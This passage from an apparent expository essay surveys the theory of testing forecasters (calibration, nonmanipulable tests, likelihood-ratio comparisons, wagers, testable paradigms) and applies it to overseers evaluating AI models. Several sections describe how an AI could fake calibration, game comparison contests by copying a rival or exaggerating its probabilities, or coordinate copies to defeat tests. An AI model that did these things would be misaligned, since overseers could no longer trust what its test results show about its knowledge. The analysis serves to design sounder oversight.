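
The overseer can instead ask for a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every future period under every possible history. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that this makes a nonmanipulable test possible. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (*A Nonmanipulable Test*, 2009) constructed such a test explicitly, without that assumption.

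Pomatto explains the idea with white and black swans, but a dam works equally well. The advisor's theory implies some probability that the dam will stand for at least N more years and eventually fail. This probability shrinks towards zero as N grows. The overseer finds the first N for which it is below 5%, and rejects the theory only if the dam stands for at least that many years and eventually fails.

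An informed advisor has less than a 5% chance of failing this test. An uninformed advisor can pick a theory at random, but each theory has its own N. However the advisor randomises, some number of years exceeds nearly all the values of N it might draw. If the dam stands for that long and then fails, the advisor almost certainly fails the test.

The overseer needs the complete theory because N depends on forecasts for distant years that may never matter. For example, if the dam fails in year 40, N still depends on what the advisor would have said in year 1,000 had the dam still been standing. The overseer can't calculate N if the advisor reports only the next year's risk each year.

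The drawback is the waiting time. If the theory puts the chance of failure at a constant 1 in 500 a year, N is 1,497 years. An advisor could stay safe for longer by claiming a chance of one in a million, which raises N to about three million years. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that every test has this weakness if an informed advisor usually passes it whatever the true law is. For any number of periods fixed in advance, an uninformed advisor can randomise so that it will probably survive that long, whatever happens. The proof cuts the test off at that date, which makes the test finite, so the minimax argument applies.

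The test also can't confirm a theory. If the dam never fails, the overseer can never rule out rejection. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) show that this can't be avoided, because an uninformed advisor can pass any test in which every pass becomes final after finitely many outcomes.

Olszewski and Sandroni's own test applies the dam idea around each sequence on a list, chosen so that every finite record is the beginning of at least one sequence on it. In the version that rejects in finite time, every finite record has some continuation that would make the test reject an uninformed advisor, though that continuation may be extremely improbable. An uninformed advisor is therefore no longer guaranteed to pass, but Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that it is likely to fail. They note that for any finite list of laws, an advisor can randomise so that it will probably pass under every law on the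 list.

### Limits on computing power

The minimax argument assumes the advisor can do unlimited computation. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test that is easy to run but apparently very hard for an ignorant advisor to pass. The overseer reads the sequence of outcomes as a code for a number, followed by a possible list of its prime factors. A sequence might encode 15, followed by 5 and 3. The overseer fails the advisor only if the list is correct and the advisor gave it a probability below 5% after seeing the number.

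An informed advisor rarely fails. Each number has only one correct list of prime factors, so if the true probability of that list is below 5%, it appears less than 5% of the time. To pass, an uninformed advisor must give at least 5% to the correct factors of every number, since any number could come up. Someone could then factor any number by drawing sequences at random from the advisor's forecasts, in about 20 draws on average. Fortnow and Vohra consider a fast method of factoring unlikely to exist, and much commercial encryption relies on factoring being hard. The overseer only has to multiply the factors together and check that they are prime. A second version of the test would require the uninformed advisor to solve still harder problems, from a class called PSPACE, which a computer can solve with modest memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

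Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, construct a test that no computer program can fake, however long it runs. They list all the programs that could produce forecasts, and for each one they find a sequence of outcomes to which it assigns a tiny probability. If one of these sequences occurs, the overseer fails any advisor that gave it a tiny probability, so every program fails on its own sequence. Programs later in the list get longer sequences, which keeps the total risk of failing an informed advisor below the chosen limit.

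Both results are weaker in practice than they sound. Fortnow and Vohra's test catches a faker only if the outcomes encode the answers to hard problems, and there is no reason to expect that of rain or dam failures. In Hu and Shmaya's test, with a 5% limit on false rejections, the sequence for the millionth program is more than a million outcomes long. Hu and Shmaya also point out that if the overseer has a deadline, some program can always fake the test, because there are only finitely many strategies to search. That search may be too long to be practical, but faking an ordinary calibration check takes only a few running totals and a random number.

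### Randomness and secrecy

Forbidding the advisor to randomise helps the overseer little. Foster and Hart describe methods without randomness that guarantee *continuous calibration*, a slightly looser standard. The overseer counts each forecast partly towards several neighbouring groups, rather than sorting forecasts into separate ones, so a tiny change in a forecast can't move a day abruptly from one group to another. The rainmaker's trick of switching the weather at exactly 50% then no longer works.

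Keeping the test secret is more promising. To rely on passing, an uninformed advisor has to know the test, or at least the odds with which the overseer will choose among several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single way of randomising forecasts works against all tests, even if the tests use only the forecasts and outcomes so far. But tossing a coin to choose between two tests doesn't help if the advisor knows both tests and that the coin is fair, because the minimax argument applies to the pair as it would to one test. The overseer needs a test that the advisor hasn't anticipated, and calibration is the easiest to anticipate.

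### Does the faker resemble an AI?

AI training can produce an advisor like the uninformed one in these proofs, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. A model rewarded for passing a calibration check could earn that reward by learning about the weather or by using a method that requires no such knowledge. The two-forecast method needs only two totals and a random number, so it is probably much easier to learn than meteorology.

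However, most of the theorems show only that a faking strategy exists. Hart says that his minimax proof doesn't construct one, and Shmaya says the same about his own. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that an advisor trying to delay rejection by a nonmanipulable test has to choose its odds very precisely. So the theorems don't imply that training would find such a strategy, and for complicated tests it may well be harder to find than real knowledge.

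What the developer rewards also matters. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather and a model forecasts 25% or 75% at random. It passes the two-forecast calibration check in the long run, but its expected Brier score is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. Training on a proper scoring rule therefore penalises this kind of faking, but training on a pass or fail verdict does not.

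The overseer can also withhold the information that faking requires. The faker in the rain example has to learn each day's outcome before making the next forecast. A model can't keep the totals if it answers every question in a new session with no access to its record, or if the overseer collects all the forecasts before any outcome is known. Either measure blocks the known ways of faking calibration, but an advisor who knows nothing can still pass a test that has to pass an informed advisor under every conceivable law.

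The overseer therefore has strong reason to worry about an AI faking knowledge on simple, familiar tests with continuous feedback, and fairly weak reason to worry on elaborate ones. In both cases, the theorems limit what the overseer can conclude from a pass. A calibrated record is some evidence of knowledge if the overseer has reasons beyond the record itself to believe the model isn't gaming the test.

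Nonmanipulable tests have a different problem when applied to AI. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine paying an expert for a theory and imposing a larger penalty if the theory later fails. An informed expert accepts, while an uninformed one who judges every gamble by its worst case declines, so the test separates them before any outcome is observed. This works only if the expert can refuse and fears the penalty. An AI system that answers every question would take part whether or not it was informed, so its participation is not evidence of knowledge.

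### Questioning an AI about hypothetical histories

An AI is much easier to test than a human expert in one respect, because an overseer can collect its forecasts for histories that never happened. Fortnow and Vohra observe that tests using such forecasts need access to the forecasting algorithm itself, which overseers of human forecasters don't have. A complete theory of 20 yes-or-no outcomes contains 1,048,575 forecasts, one for each history that could precede each outcome. A person making one forecast a minute without stopping would need almost two years, but an overseer can put the same questions to many copies of a model at once.

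Some tests require far fewer questions. For the dam, the overseer needs only the forecasts along a single history, in which the dam keeps standing. The overseer asks for the chance of failure next year, then the chance in the following year if the dam survives, and so on. If the advisor always answers 1 in 500, the overseer needs 1,497 questions to find N.

The model's answers about hypothetical histories are useful only if it would give the same answers when the history was real. The overseer can partly check this by storing the answers, keeping an unchanged copy of the model, and comparing the answers with its later forecasts if one of the hypothetical histories comes true. This also commits the model to a theory before the outcomes arrive. But the uninformed advisor in the proofs makes the same commitment, because it picks a theory at random at the start and then keeps to it.

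Questioning an AI therefore makes a complete theory easy to obtain, but the tester must still wait for outcomes that could refute it. The dam's overseer could have all 1,497 answers by the end of the day, but would still have to wait 1,497 years before the test could reject the advisor.

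## Testing an advisor against a rival forecaster

Comparison with a second forecaster can expose, within a fixed time, an ignorant advisor that would pass if tested alone. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, studied a test in which two experts forecast the same series of events. The overseer uses the likelihood ratio to choose the expert whose probabilities for the actual outcomes have the larger product.

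Suppose one of the two experts is informed, but the overseer doesn't know which. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that, with high probability, either the overseer chooses the informed expert or the other expert's forecasts were close to the informed one's on all but a fixed number of dates. That number depends on what counts as close and on how small a risk of error the overseer wants, but not on the true law or the uninformed expert's strategy. The overseer needs no prior knowledge of the true law and no forecasts for histories that never happen.

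### Why the uninformed expert falls behind

Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening, the informed expert says 80%, and the uninformed expert says 60%. Consider the uninformed expert's product divided by the informed expert's. An event that happens multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.4/0.2 = 2. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. The same is true for any true probability p and any forecast q:

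p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

Therefore, no strategy can make the ratio grow on average, and the uninformed expert has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever leading by a factor of 20.

The ratio's average stays at 1 only because of rare, very large values. The ratio usually shrinks, and we can measure how fast by using its square root. If the two forecasts differ by at least ten percentage points, each question multiplies the square root by an average of at most √(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.995. After 600 such questions, the average square root is at most 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The uninformed expert leads only if the square root is above 1, so its chance of leading is at most about 5%. If the forecasts differ by at least 20 points, about 150 questions give the same limit. The bound holds even if the expert decides when to disagree as it goes along. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's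 own proof uses a 1992 result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine on how fast such ratios converge.

The overseer sees both sets of forecasts and can easily count the disagreements. If there are few, the overseer may choose the wrong expert, but that expert's forecasts will have been nearly as good as the other's.

### Why the minimax argument no longer works

An uninformed advisor can pass a test taken alone because there is a good forecast for every way the rainmaker might randomise. Suppose the rainmaker tosses a fair coin each morning and sets the chance of rain at 80% for heads and 20% for tails. For anyone who can't see the coin, the correct forecast is 50% every day. An overseer who tests one advisor alone has to pass this forecast, because it correctly describes the rainmaker's whole procedure. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe this as reducing two stages of chance, here the coin toss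 and the weather, to one.

A rival that sees the coin will say 80% or 20%. After 20 days, it has about a 91% chance of being ahead of an advisor that always says 50%. The advisor no longer has a good reply to this rainmaker, so the minimax theorem can't guarantee it a strategy that works against every rainmaker.

### Checking every pair of forecasts

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed a different test, *cross-calibration*. The overseer divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and in each period both experts name an interval at the same time. The overseer then groups the periods by the pair of intervals named. An expert passes if, for every pair that keeps recurring, the long-run frequency of the event in those periods falls within the interval the expert named.

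Their example is a forecast of rising unemployment. If one expert says 40% and the other says 30%, unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one expert will fail if such disagreements continue forever. In the coin example, the advisor that always says 50% is calibrated on its own. But it fails because it rains on 80% of the days when the rival says 80% and on 20% of the days when the rival says 20%.

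If an advisor passes, p(q, r) equals q to within the width of an interval, so the overseer could defer to the advisor rather than to this rival.

An informed expert passes with probability one, whatever the other experts do. An uninformed expert facing an informed one can pass only if it names the same interval or a neighbouring one in all but finitely many periods. Feinberg and Stewart prove that, for any strategy the uninformed expert uses, the set of true laws under which this has a positive chance of happening is "category one". Such a set is small in a topological sense, because it is a countable union of sets that each entirely miss some smaller region within every region.

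A set can be small in this sense without being improbable. Feinberg and Stewart prove that the sequences on which any given law is calibrated form a category one set, yet those sequences have a probability of 100% under that law. They use this notion of smallness partly because there is no natural uniform probability over all possible laws. Their theorem therefore rules out a strategy that works under every law, but it doesn't show how often an uninformed expert would pass in practice.

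Cross-calibration also takes longer. The overseer can reach a fairly reliable verdict in finite time, but unlike the likelihood-ratio test, cross-calibration may have no single deadline that suits every law and strategy. Its advantage is that the overseer can reject both experts. If a fair coin decides whether it rains, the likelihood-ratio test will almost certainly favour a forecaster who always gives a 60% chance of rain over one who always gives 10%, while cross-calibration with intervals five percentage points wide will reject both.

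### Ranking the experts instead of choosing one

An overseer who always chooses the expert with the larger product may reject an informed expert over a trivial difference. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, an informed expert says there is a 95% chance of rain on the first day, the rival says 100%, and they agree on every later day. The true chance is 95%, and rain on the first day puts the rival ahead forever, so the informed expert loses 95% of the time. This doesn't contradict Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee, since the forecasts differ on only one day.

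Kavaler and Smorodinsky instead give each expert a rank between 0 and 1, with the two ranks adding up to 1. They require three properties:

- *Anonymous*: swapping the experts swaps their ranks, so only the forecasts and outcomes matter.
- *Error-free*: a low rank requires a low relative probability. If the first expert's rank ends up below 0.1 on some set of records, that expert must have given the set at most one-ninth of the probability the second expert gave it.
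- *Reasonable*: the reverse must be possible. If the first expert gave a set of records less than one-ninth of the probability the second gave it, the second must see some chance that a record in the set occurs and leaves the first with a rank below 0.1.

The same conditions apply at other cut-offs, such as 0.2 with a ratio of one-quarter. If f is the probability the first expert gave to the whole record and g is the probability the second gave to it, the rank

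f/(f + g)

satisfies all three. In the example with 95% and 100%, the informed expert gets 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49, so the overseer would treat the two as nearly equal.

Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening, the first forecaster always says 80%, and the second always says 60%. Each event that happens multiplies f/g by 4/3, and each that doesn't cuts it in half.

| Events that happen | f/g | First forecaster's rank |
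|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 8 of 10 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 9 of 10 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| 40 of 50 | 97 | 0.99 |

The first forecaster knows the true probabilities but will still be behind about 32% of the time after ten questions and 6% after fifty.

Any other test that is anonymous, reasonable and error-free must agree with f/(f + g) in the long run, except on records to which both experts give zero probability. Suppose f/(f + g) is above 0.9 on some set of records, but another test gives the first expert a rank below 0.6 on all of them. The second expert gave this set at most one-ninth of the probability the first gave it, so a reasonable test must give the first expert a high rank on at least some of these records. Suppose instead that the other test gives the first expert a rank above 0.9 where f/(f + g) is below 0.6. The second expert gave these records at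 least two-thirds of the probability the first did, so the test isn't error-free.

The rank also has a Bayesian interpretation: it is the probability that the first expert is right, for an overseer who began by assuming that exactly one of the two was right and that each was equally likely to be. If that assumption is false, the rank can mislead. In the fair coin example, if five of ten days are rainy, the forecaster who always says 60% has a rank of 0.99 against the one who always says 10%, although neither is right. The informed forecaster's rank in the table is no higher after fifty questions.

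### Why no comparison is perfect

Kavaler and Smorodinsky call a test *ideal* if it is certain to identify the correct forecaster whenever the two forecasters' laws differ, and they prove that no ideal test exists. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on the first day, the other gives 60%, and they agree from then on. Because both consider rain and no rain possible on the first day, any set of records with zero probability under one law also has zero probability under the other. If a test is certain to favour the first forecaster when the first is right, the records on which it does anything else have zero probability under both laws. The test is therefore also certain to favour the first forecaster when the second is right.

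An ideal test exists if the overseer only has to compare probability laws that an endless record would separate completely. For example, if each forecaster repeats a fixed probability and the two differ, the overseer can tell from the long-run frequency which forecaster is right, if either is.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, studied a test with no deadline, in which an expert wins only if the likelihood ratio in its favor grows without limit. An early run of bad forecasts doesn't affect the result, as long as neither expert gave zero probability to something that happened. The test suits an advisor that has the right kind of model but needs data to estimate its parameters. With a deadline, the same early mistakes can make the advisor lose, so an overseer may want to leave a learning period out of the score.

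They also find that cross-calibration is error-free but not reasonable. For example, one expert may be certain that it will rain every day, while the other is certain that the first day will be dry and every later day wet. If the second expert is right, both pass, because the overseer checks only pairs of forecasts that keep recurring. But f/(f + g) would have dropped the first expert's rank to zero after one day, because that expert had said a dry first day was impossible.

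### When every expert is uninformed

In 2009 Olszewski and Sandroni studied tests that compare experts and rarely reject one that reports the true probabilities. They proved that if every expert is uninformed, the experts can randomise their forecasts, without coordinating, so that all of them will probably pass whatever happens.

For a test with a deadline, an imaginary four-player game shows why. Two experts announce all their probabilities in advance. Each expert has its own rainmaker, who chooses the outcomes for that expert's test and wants the expert to fail. By John Nash's theorem, a finite game like this has an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

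In equilibrium, each expert could switch to reporting the odds with which its rainmaker chooses the outcomes. That choice is independent of the other expert's forecasts, so these odds are the true probabilities, and the expert would pass with a probability of, say, 95%. Its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. Since the rainmaker chooses the worst outcomes for that strategy, the strategy gives the expert at least a 95% chance of passing whatever the outcomes are. If both experts use their equilibrium strategies in the real test, each will pass with a probability of about 95%.

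This argument fails if one of the experts is informed, because that expert's forecasts are then related to the outcomes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's positive result assumes that one expert is informed, while Olszewski and Sandroni's negative result assumes that none is. When both experts are ignorant, the likelihood-ratio test still produces a winner, but the overseer learns only which expert happened to do better.

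Feinberg and Stewart partly solved the problem with a stricter version of cross-calibration. Its intervals don't share endpoints, so a frequency on a boundary belongs to only one of them. Two uninformed experts then have no chance of both passing, except on a category one set of outcome sequences. But the stricter test also rejects some informed experts. For example, the true probabilities might approach a boundary from below, so that the expert always names the lower interval while the long-run frequency belongs to the upper one.

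Even the strict test can't guarantee that every uninformed expert will fail, because one that knows the others' strategies can construct a strategy that passes. Feinberg and Stewart also assume that the experts randomise independently, since experts that could correlate their forecasts could act as a single expert and pass together.

### Setting two AI models against each other

When an overseer compares two AI models, the winner's score alone shows only which model to prefer, not whether either is informed. The overseer needs some other reason to think a model is informed, such as its having a dam's seepage records while the other model has only the dam's age. The overseer could instead build a rival designed to expose ignorance, which requires ruling out some laws in advance.

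Two models are also less independent than two strangers. Copies of one model that use the same source of random numbers will make the same random choices without communicating, which breaks Feinberg and Stewart's assumption. Models from different developers may make similar mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. If they do, a close contest between them is poor evidence that either is right.

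An advisor that sees its rival's forecasts before giving its own can win without adding any knowledge. It could copy all of them except one, changing an 80% to 81%. If 80% is the correct probability, the advisor has an 80% chance of finishing with the larger product. Ranking by f/(f + g) nearly removes this advantage, since the advisor's rank would be only about 0.503 even if the event happened. The overseer can also prevent this by collecting both models' forecasts at the same time, as the comparison tests assume.

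Rewarding only the winner can distort forecasts even if neither model sees the other's. *WOMAC* (2025) points out that the usual forecasting competition, in which the best total score wins, doesn't give experts an incentive to report their real probabilities when outcomes are noisy. A model that is likely to lose a close contest may improve its chance of winning by exaggerating its probabilities, since it could then win by luck. Training models to win such contests would reward this exaggeration. A developer could avoid this by rewarding each model according to its own proper score.

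### Wagers between experts

The overseer can also learn from whether an expert is willing to bet. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposed a contract that pays an expert according to how far its Brier score beats its rival's, plus a small bonus. An expert that does worse than its rival pays the difference.

Suppose each 0.01 of Brier score is worth $1 and the bonus is $5. If the true probability is p and the rival says r, an informed expert expects to receive

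$100 × (p − r)² + $5.

An informed expert expects to gain at least $5 whatever the rival forecasts, so it accepts. An uninformed expert thinks the true probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Its safest forecast is 50%, but if the true probability is 80% and the rival forecasts that, the expert expects to lose $9 on the scores and $4 overall. It will refuse if it judges the wager by its worst case. An expert that can place the probability within ten percentage points risks losing only $1 on the scores, so it will accept.

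One outcome is enough to settle the wager, because the overseer learns what it needs when the experts accept or refuse. But the argument depends on the size of the bonus. The formula in Barreras and Riascos's proof would set it at $18 here, which is too high, because the uninformed expert could say 50% and expect at least $9 in the worst case. The argument works if the bonus is below $9. Barreras and Riascos suggest finding a suitable bonus by asking the experts which probabilities they consider plausible, but an uninformed expert who knows why they are being asked has a reason to exaggerate the range.

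Barreras and Riascos assume only that an uninformed expert thinks its rival might be informed, not that either expert is. They acknowledge that the wager fails if two uninformed experts can give identical forecasts, because their scores then cancel and each collects the bonus. Two copies of an AI model could easily give identical forecasts.

A model trained to maximise its average reward may also accept the wager for a different reason. If it assigns only a 10% chance to the rival being informed, and predicts that otherwise both will forecast 50%, its expected loss on the scores is $0.90, which is less than the $5 bonus. The wager would screen out this model only if the model chose based on the worst case.

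### Experts who can find out more

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, drop both the rival and the worst-case assumption. Their expert may begin with the same beliefs as a charlatan but can pay for more information before making a forecast. They show that if experts can't acquire more information, a charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept, whatever the charlatan believes.

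Their contract offers the expert a fixed payment. The expert names the outcome it considers least likely and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. In one of their examples, a trial has two possible outcomes, and one of two theories is true. Each theory gives a different outcome a 75% chance. A pilot study points to the true theory 75% of the time.

Suppose the payment is $45, the penalty is $100 and the pilot study costs $5. Without the study, someone who considers the theories equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. A charlatan, who can't run the study, therefore expects to lose $5 and refuses the contract. An expert runs the study and names the outcome that its result makes less likely. This lowers the chance of paying the penalty to 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%, so the expert expects to gain $45 − $37.50 − $5 = $2.50 and accepts. An overseer could use a contract like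 this to distinguish an AI system that can commission useful inspections from one that can't, if the system can decline and its training makes it respond to the payments.

A charlatan refuses this contract only if it gives both outcomes a probability above 45%. A charlatan that gives one outcome a 60% chance will name the other, expect to gain $5, and accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan and still be acceptable to every expert. A charlatan might already hold any belief that an expert could reach after learning, so a contract that is a losing bet at every such belief would be a losing bet for the expert too.

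The overseer also needs to know roughly how much the expert can learn and at what cost. If the pilot study cost $15 instead of $5, an expert who began with even odds would expect to lose $7.50 by running it and $5 by guessing, and so would also refuse. If the overseer then raised the penalty to $200 and the payment to $95, the expert would expect to gain $5 and would accept, while a charlatan with the same beliefs would still expect to lose $5.

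## Building a reference that an ignorant advisor cannot reliably beat

An ignorant advisor can almost always beat a published reference by a tiny margin if it copies the reference but rules out one sequence of outcomes at random. Pomatto (2021) uses this trick in *Testable forecasts* to show why an overseer may need to restrict the forecasts an advisor can give.

Building the reference after seeing the advisor's forecasts, as Pomatto's lectures allow, doesn't solve the problem if the test has a deadline. Sandroni's theorem covers every such test that usually passes an informed advisor, whatever the true law is. The overseer has to either demand a larger lead or rule out some laws in advance.

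### Requiring a margin

Suppose the advisor passes only if its likelihood ratio reaches some number L, such as 20. If the outcomes follow the reference, this ratio averages 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1/L chance of reaching L, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. Any set of forecasts therefore has at most a 1/L chance of passing when the outcomes follow the reference. Choosing forecasts at random doesn't help, since it only averages chances that are each at most 1/L. So for every strategy, there is at least one sequence of outcomes on which the advisor's chance of passing is 1/L or less.

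An ignorant advisor can come very close to this limit. With ten outcomes, a reference that gives each one 50%, and L = 20, the advisor can pick 51 of the 1,024 possible sequences at random and give each a probability of 1/51. It passes if the actual sequence is among them, and the chance of that is 4.98%.

The bound requires no assumptions about the true law, but the tradeoff is that the overseer rejects informed advisors whose law is close to the reference. Suppose the true probability is 60% on each of 100 independent questions and the reference assigns 50%. An advisor that correctly assigns 60% reaches a ratio of 20 only if at least 63 of the events happen, which has a 31% chance. If the true probability is 51%, the informed advisor can't pass, because its ratio would be only 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7, even if all 100 events happened.

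A different test would not remove this difficulty. The *total variation distance* between two laws is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Over 100 questions, the 60% and 50% laws differ most on whether at least 56 events happen, which has probability 82.1% under the first and 13.6% under the second, so the distance is 0.685. If a test passes the informed advisor 95% of the time, the same forecasts must pass at least 26% of the time when the reference is right. To lower that 26% to 5%, an overseer needs a reference at a distance of at least 0.9 from every law an informed advisor might report.

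### Ruling out some laws in advance

Pomatto's overseer accepts forecasts only if they come from a *paradigm*, a set of laws that the overseer considers possible. The paradigm might express a scientific theory or earlier experience with similar outcomes. For example, the overseer might know that the outcomes are tosses of a single coin but not know its bias. The copying trick then fails because a coin with a fixed bias gives the same probability to every sequence with the same number of heads, so the advisor can't give only one of them zero probability.

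A paradigm is *testable* if, for any small ε, the overseer can find a test with these properties:

- An advisor that reports the true law passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever law in the paradigm is true.
- For every strategy an uninformed advisor might use, there is some law in the paradigm under which it passes with probability at most ε.
- The overseer knows in advance how many outcomes the verdict will take, although this number may depend on the law the advisor announces.

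To build the reference, the overseer assigns weights, called a *prior*, to the laws in the paradigm. The reference gives each sequence the weighted average of the probabilities that the laws give it. Pomatto proved that a paradigm is testable exactly when, for every ε, some prior over its laws (or limits of its laws) produces an average at a distance of at least 1 − ε from every law in the paradigm. The overseer passes the advisor if the advisor's law gives the actual record a higher probability than this average does.

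Such a test can pass an advisor that announces a law P from the paradigm whenever P makes the observed record more likely than the averaged prediction Q does. With enough outcomes, the records that pass have a total probability above 1 − ε under P and below ε under Q, because the gap between the two totals approaches the distance between P and Q. An advisor that knows the true law and announces it therefore nearly always passes. Now suppose the rainmaker secretly draws a law from the prior and lets it govern the outcomes. For an advisor that can't see the draw, the outcomes follow Q, so any law it announces has less than an ε chance of passing. That chance is an average over the laws the rainmaker might draw, so under at least one of them the advisor's chance of passing is also below ε.

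The converse also uses the minimax theorem, this time in the overseer's favor. If no strategy guarantees an uninformed advisor more than an ε chance of passing, the rainmaker can choose a single mixture of laws under which every strategy passes with probability at most ε. Each law in the paradigm passes with probability at least 1 − ε when it is true and at most ε under this mixture, so its distance from the mixture is at least 1 − 2ε. Without a paradigm, an ignorant advisor would announce the mixture itself, which the overseer would have promised to pass. A testable paradigm excludes the mixture, so the overseer rejects it immediately.

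It follows that a paradigm is not testable if it contains all averages of its laws and their limits, as Olszewski and Sandroni had shown. Leaving out some averages may not be enough to make it testable. Pomatto gives the example of a paradigm that excludes only laws under which the first outcome has a probability between 25% and 75%. Any average of its laws is still within about 0.25 of some law in the paradigm. But Pomatto notes that, according to *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, an overseer who offers a contract with payments can separate informed from uninformed experts exactly when the paradigm leaves out some average of its laws.

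A paradigm can also be too small. If the overseer knows that the coin's bias is either 0.3 or 0.7, an ignorant advisor can name one at random and be right half the time. To keep such guesses from succeeding more than 5% of the time, the paradigm must contain at least about 20 laws that can be distinguished by their outcomes. An overseer who learns more about the coin may therefore make a testable paradigm untestable.

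### Markov processes and small errors

In a *Markov process*, the probability of the next outcome depends only on the current one. For example, the chance of rain tomorrow might be 70% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. An overseer who knows that the weather works this way, but not the two probabilities, can treat every pair of values as equally likely. If rain followed seven of the first ten wet days, the resulting reference gives rain a chance of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%, after the next wet day.

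Pomatto proves that this paradigm is testable. If the advisor's 70% is correct, rain follows exactly 70% of wet days in an endless record, so the advisor's law gives this event a probability of 1. The reference spreads its probability over every number between 0 and 1, so it gives exactly 70% a probability of 0. The distance between the advisor's law and the reference is therefore 1, the largest possible.

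The opposite happens if the overseer trusts a model except for small errors. Economists often allow for such errors by considering all laws that are close to a baseline. Pomatto measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is a law's expected lead over the baseline in logarithmic score, across the entire record, if that law is true. If no law in the paradigm has an expected lead above α, then every average of these laws is within a distance of √(1 − e^(−α)) of the baseline. This bound is below 1, so the paradigm is not testable if it includes the baseline.

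With α = 0.1, the distance is at most 0.31. An ignorant advisor can announce the baseline as its forecast. A test that passes this forecast 95% of the time when the baseline is true must also pass it at least 64% of the time under every other law in the paradigm. The overseer therefore can't reliably tell whether an advisor knows the model's small errors, however many outcomes arrive.

Errors that are small by this measure may still be important. Suppose the true risk of a dam failure is 0.002 a year, and the baseline gives the historical rate of 0.00048. An advisor that knows the true risk has an expected lead of only 0.013 over ten years, but the difference between the two rates could decide whether the overseer pays for repairs.

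### Why the overseer should use likelihood ratios

Pomatto also shows that the overseer can't do better with another kind of test. He measures how easy a test is to manipulate by the highest chance of passing that an uninformed advisor can guarantee across all the laws in the paradigm. Once the overseer fixes the number of outcomes needed to judge each law and the minimum chance that an informed advisor passes, such as 95%, some likelihood-ratio test against an averaged prediction is the hardest to manipulate.

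The proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about deciding between two fully specified laws. Among tests with the same chance of accepting a law when it is true, one that compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold has the lowest chance of accepting that law when the other is true. In Pomatto's test, the two laws are the advisor's and the reference's. The overseer first finds the prior that makes the reference hardest for an ignorant advisor to beat, then sets a separate threshold for each law the advisor might announce.

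This result applies to every paradigm, but the best test for an untestable paradigm may be poor. Finding the best prior can also be hard because it requires minimising over all possible priors. In the coin and weather examples, a uniform prior is simple and good enough.

A test with a fixed deadline can work with only the forecasts that the advisor gives as the outcomes arrive, unlike the nonmanipulable tests that require a complete theory. The overseer still has to check that these forecasts could come from a law in the paradigm. This is simple for a coin of fixed bias, because the advisor must give the same probability every time. For more complicated paradigms, the overseer can ask an AI advisor what it would have forecast if the earlier outcomes had been different.

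### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose an advisor claims to know a coin's chance of heads, and the overseer gives every value between 0 and 1 equal weight. The reference starts at 50%. After t tosses with h heads, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2).

For a record of 100 tosses, this reference assigns each number of heads from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101. The advisor and the reference both assign equal probability to every order of the same heads and tails, so only the number of heads affects the comparison. The advisor passes if the bias it named gives the number of heads in the record a probability above 1/101.

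If the true bias is 0.7, an informed advisor passes when there are between 61 and 79 heads, which happens about 96% of the time. An advisor that names a bias at random passes only if its number is close to the observed frequency. With exactly 70 heads, for example, the number must be between about 0.60 and 0.79. This advisor's overall chance of passing is about 19%.

| Tosses | Informed advisor passes | Uniformly random guess passes |
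|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 96% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 3% |

A cleverer strategy can't guarantee much more. For any bias, at most 21 of the 101 possible numbers of heads have a probability above 1/101. So if the rainmaker draws the bias uniformly, any strategy has at most a 21/101 (21%) chance of passing after 100 tosses. After 10,000 tosses, the limit is about 3%.

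The ignorant advisor's chances fall slowly because the reference is learning too. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the reference gives heads a probability of 70%, so the informed advisor can gain little from then on. Its lead over the reference is about 9 to 1 after those 100 tosses and only about 87 to 1 after 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads. An overseer who demanded a ratio of 20 to 1 after 100 tosses would always reject the informed advisor. After 10,000 tosses, the informed advisor would reach that ratio about 91% of the time.

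These results depend on making the advisor name a single bias. If the overseer also accepts "every bias is equally likely" as a forecast, an ignorant advisor can announce the reference itself. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, studied the larger paradigm that contains every such mixture of coins. They point out that an uninformed advisor can manipulate any test that has a deadline and usually passes informed advisors, even though the overseer can estimate the coin's bias as precisely as they like from a long enough record.

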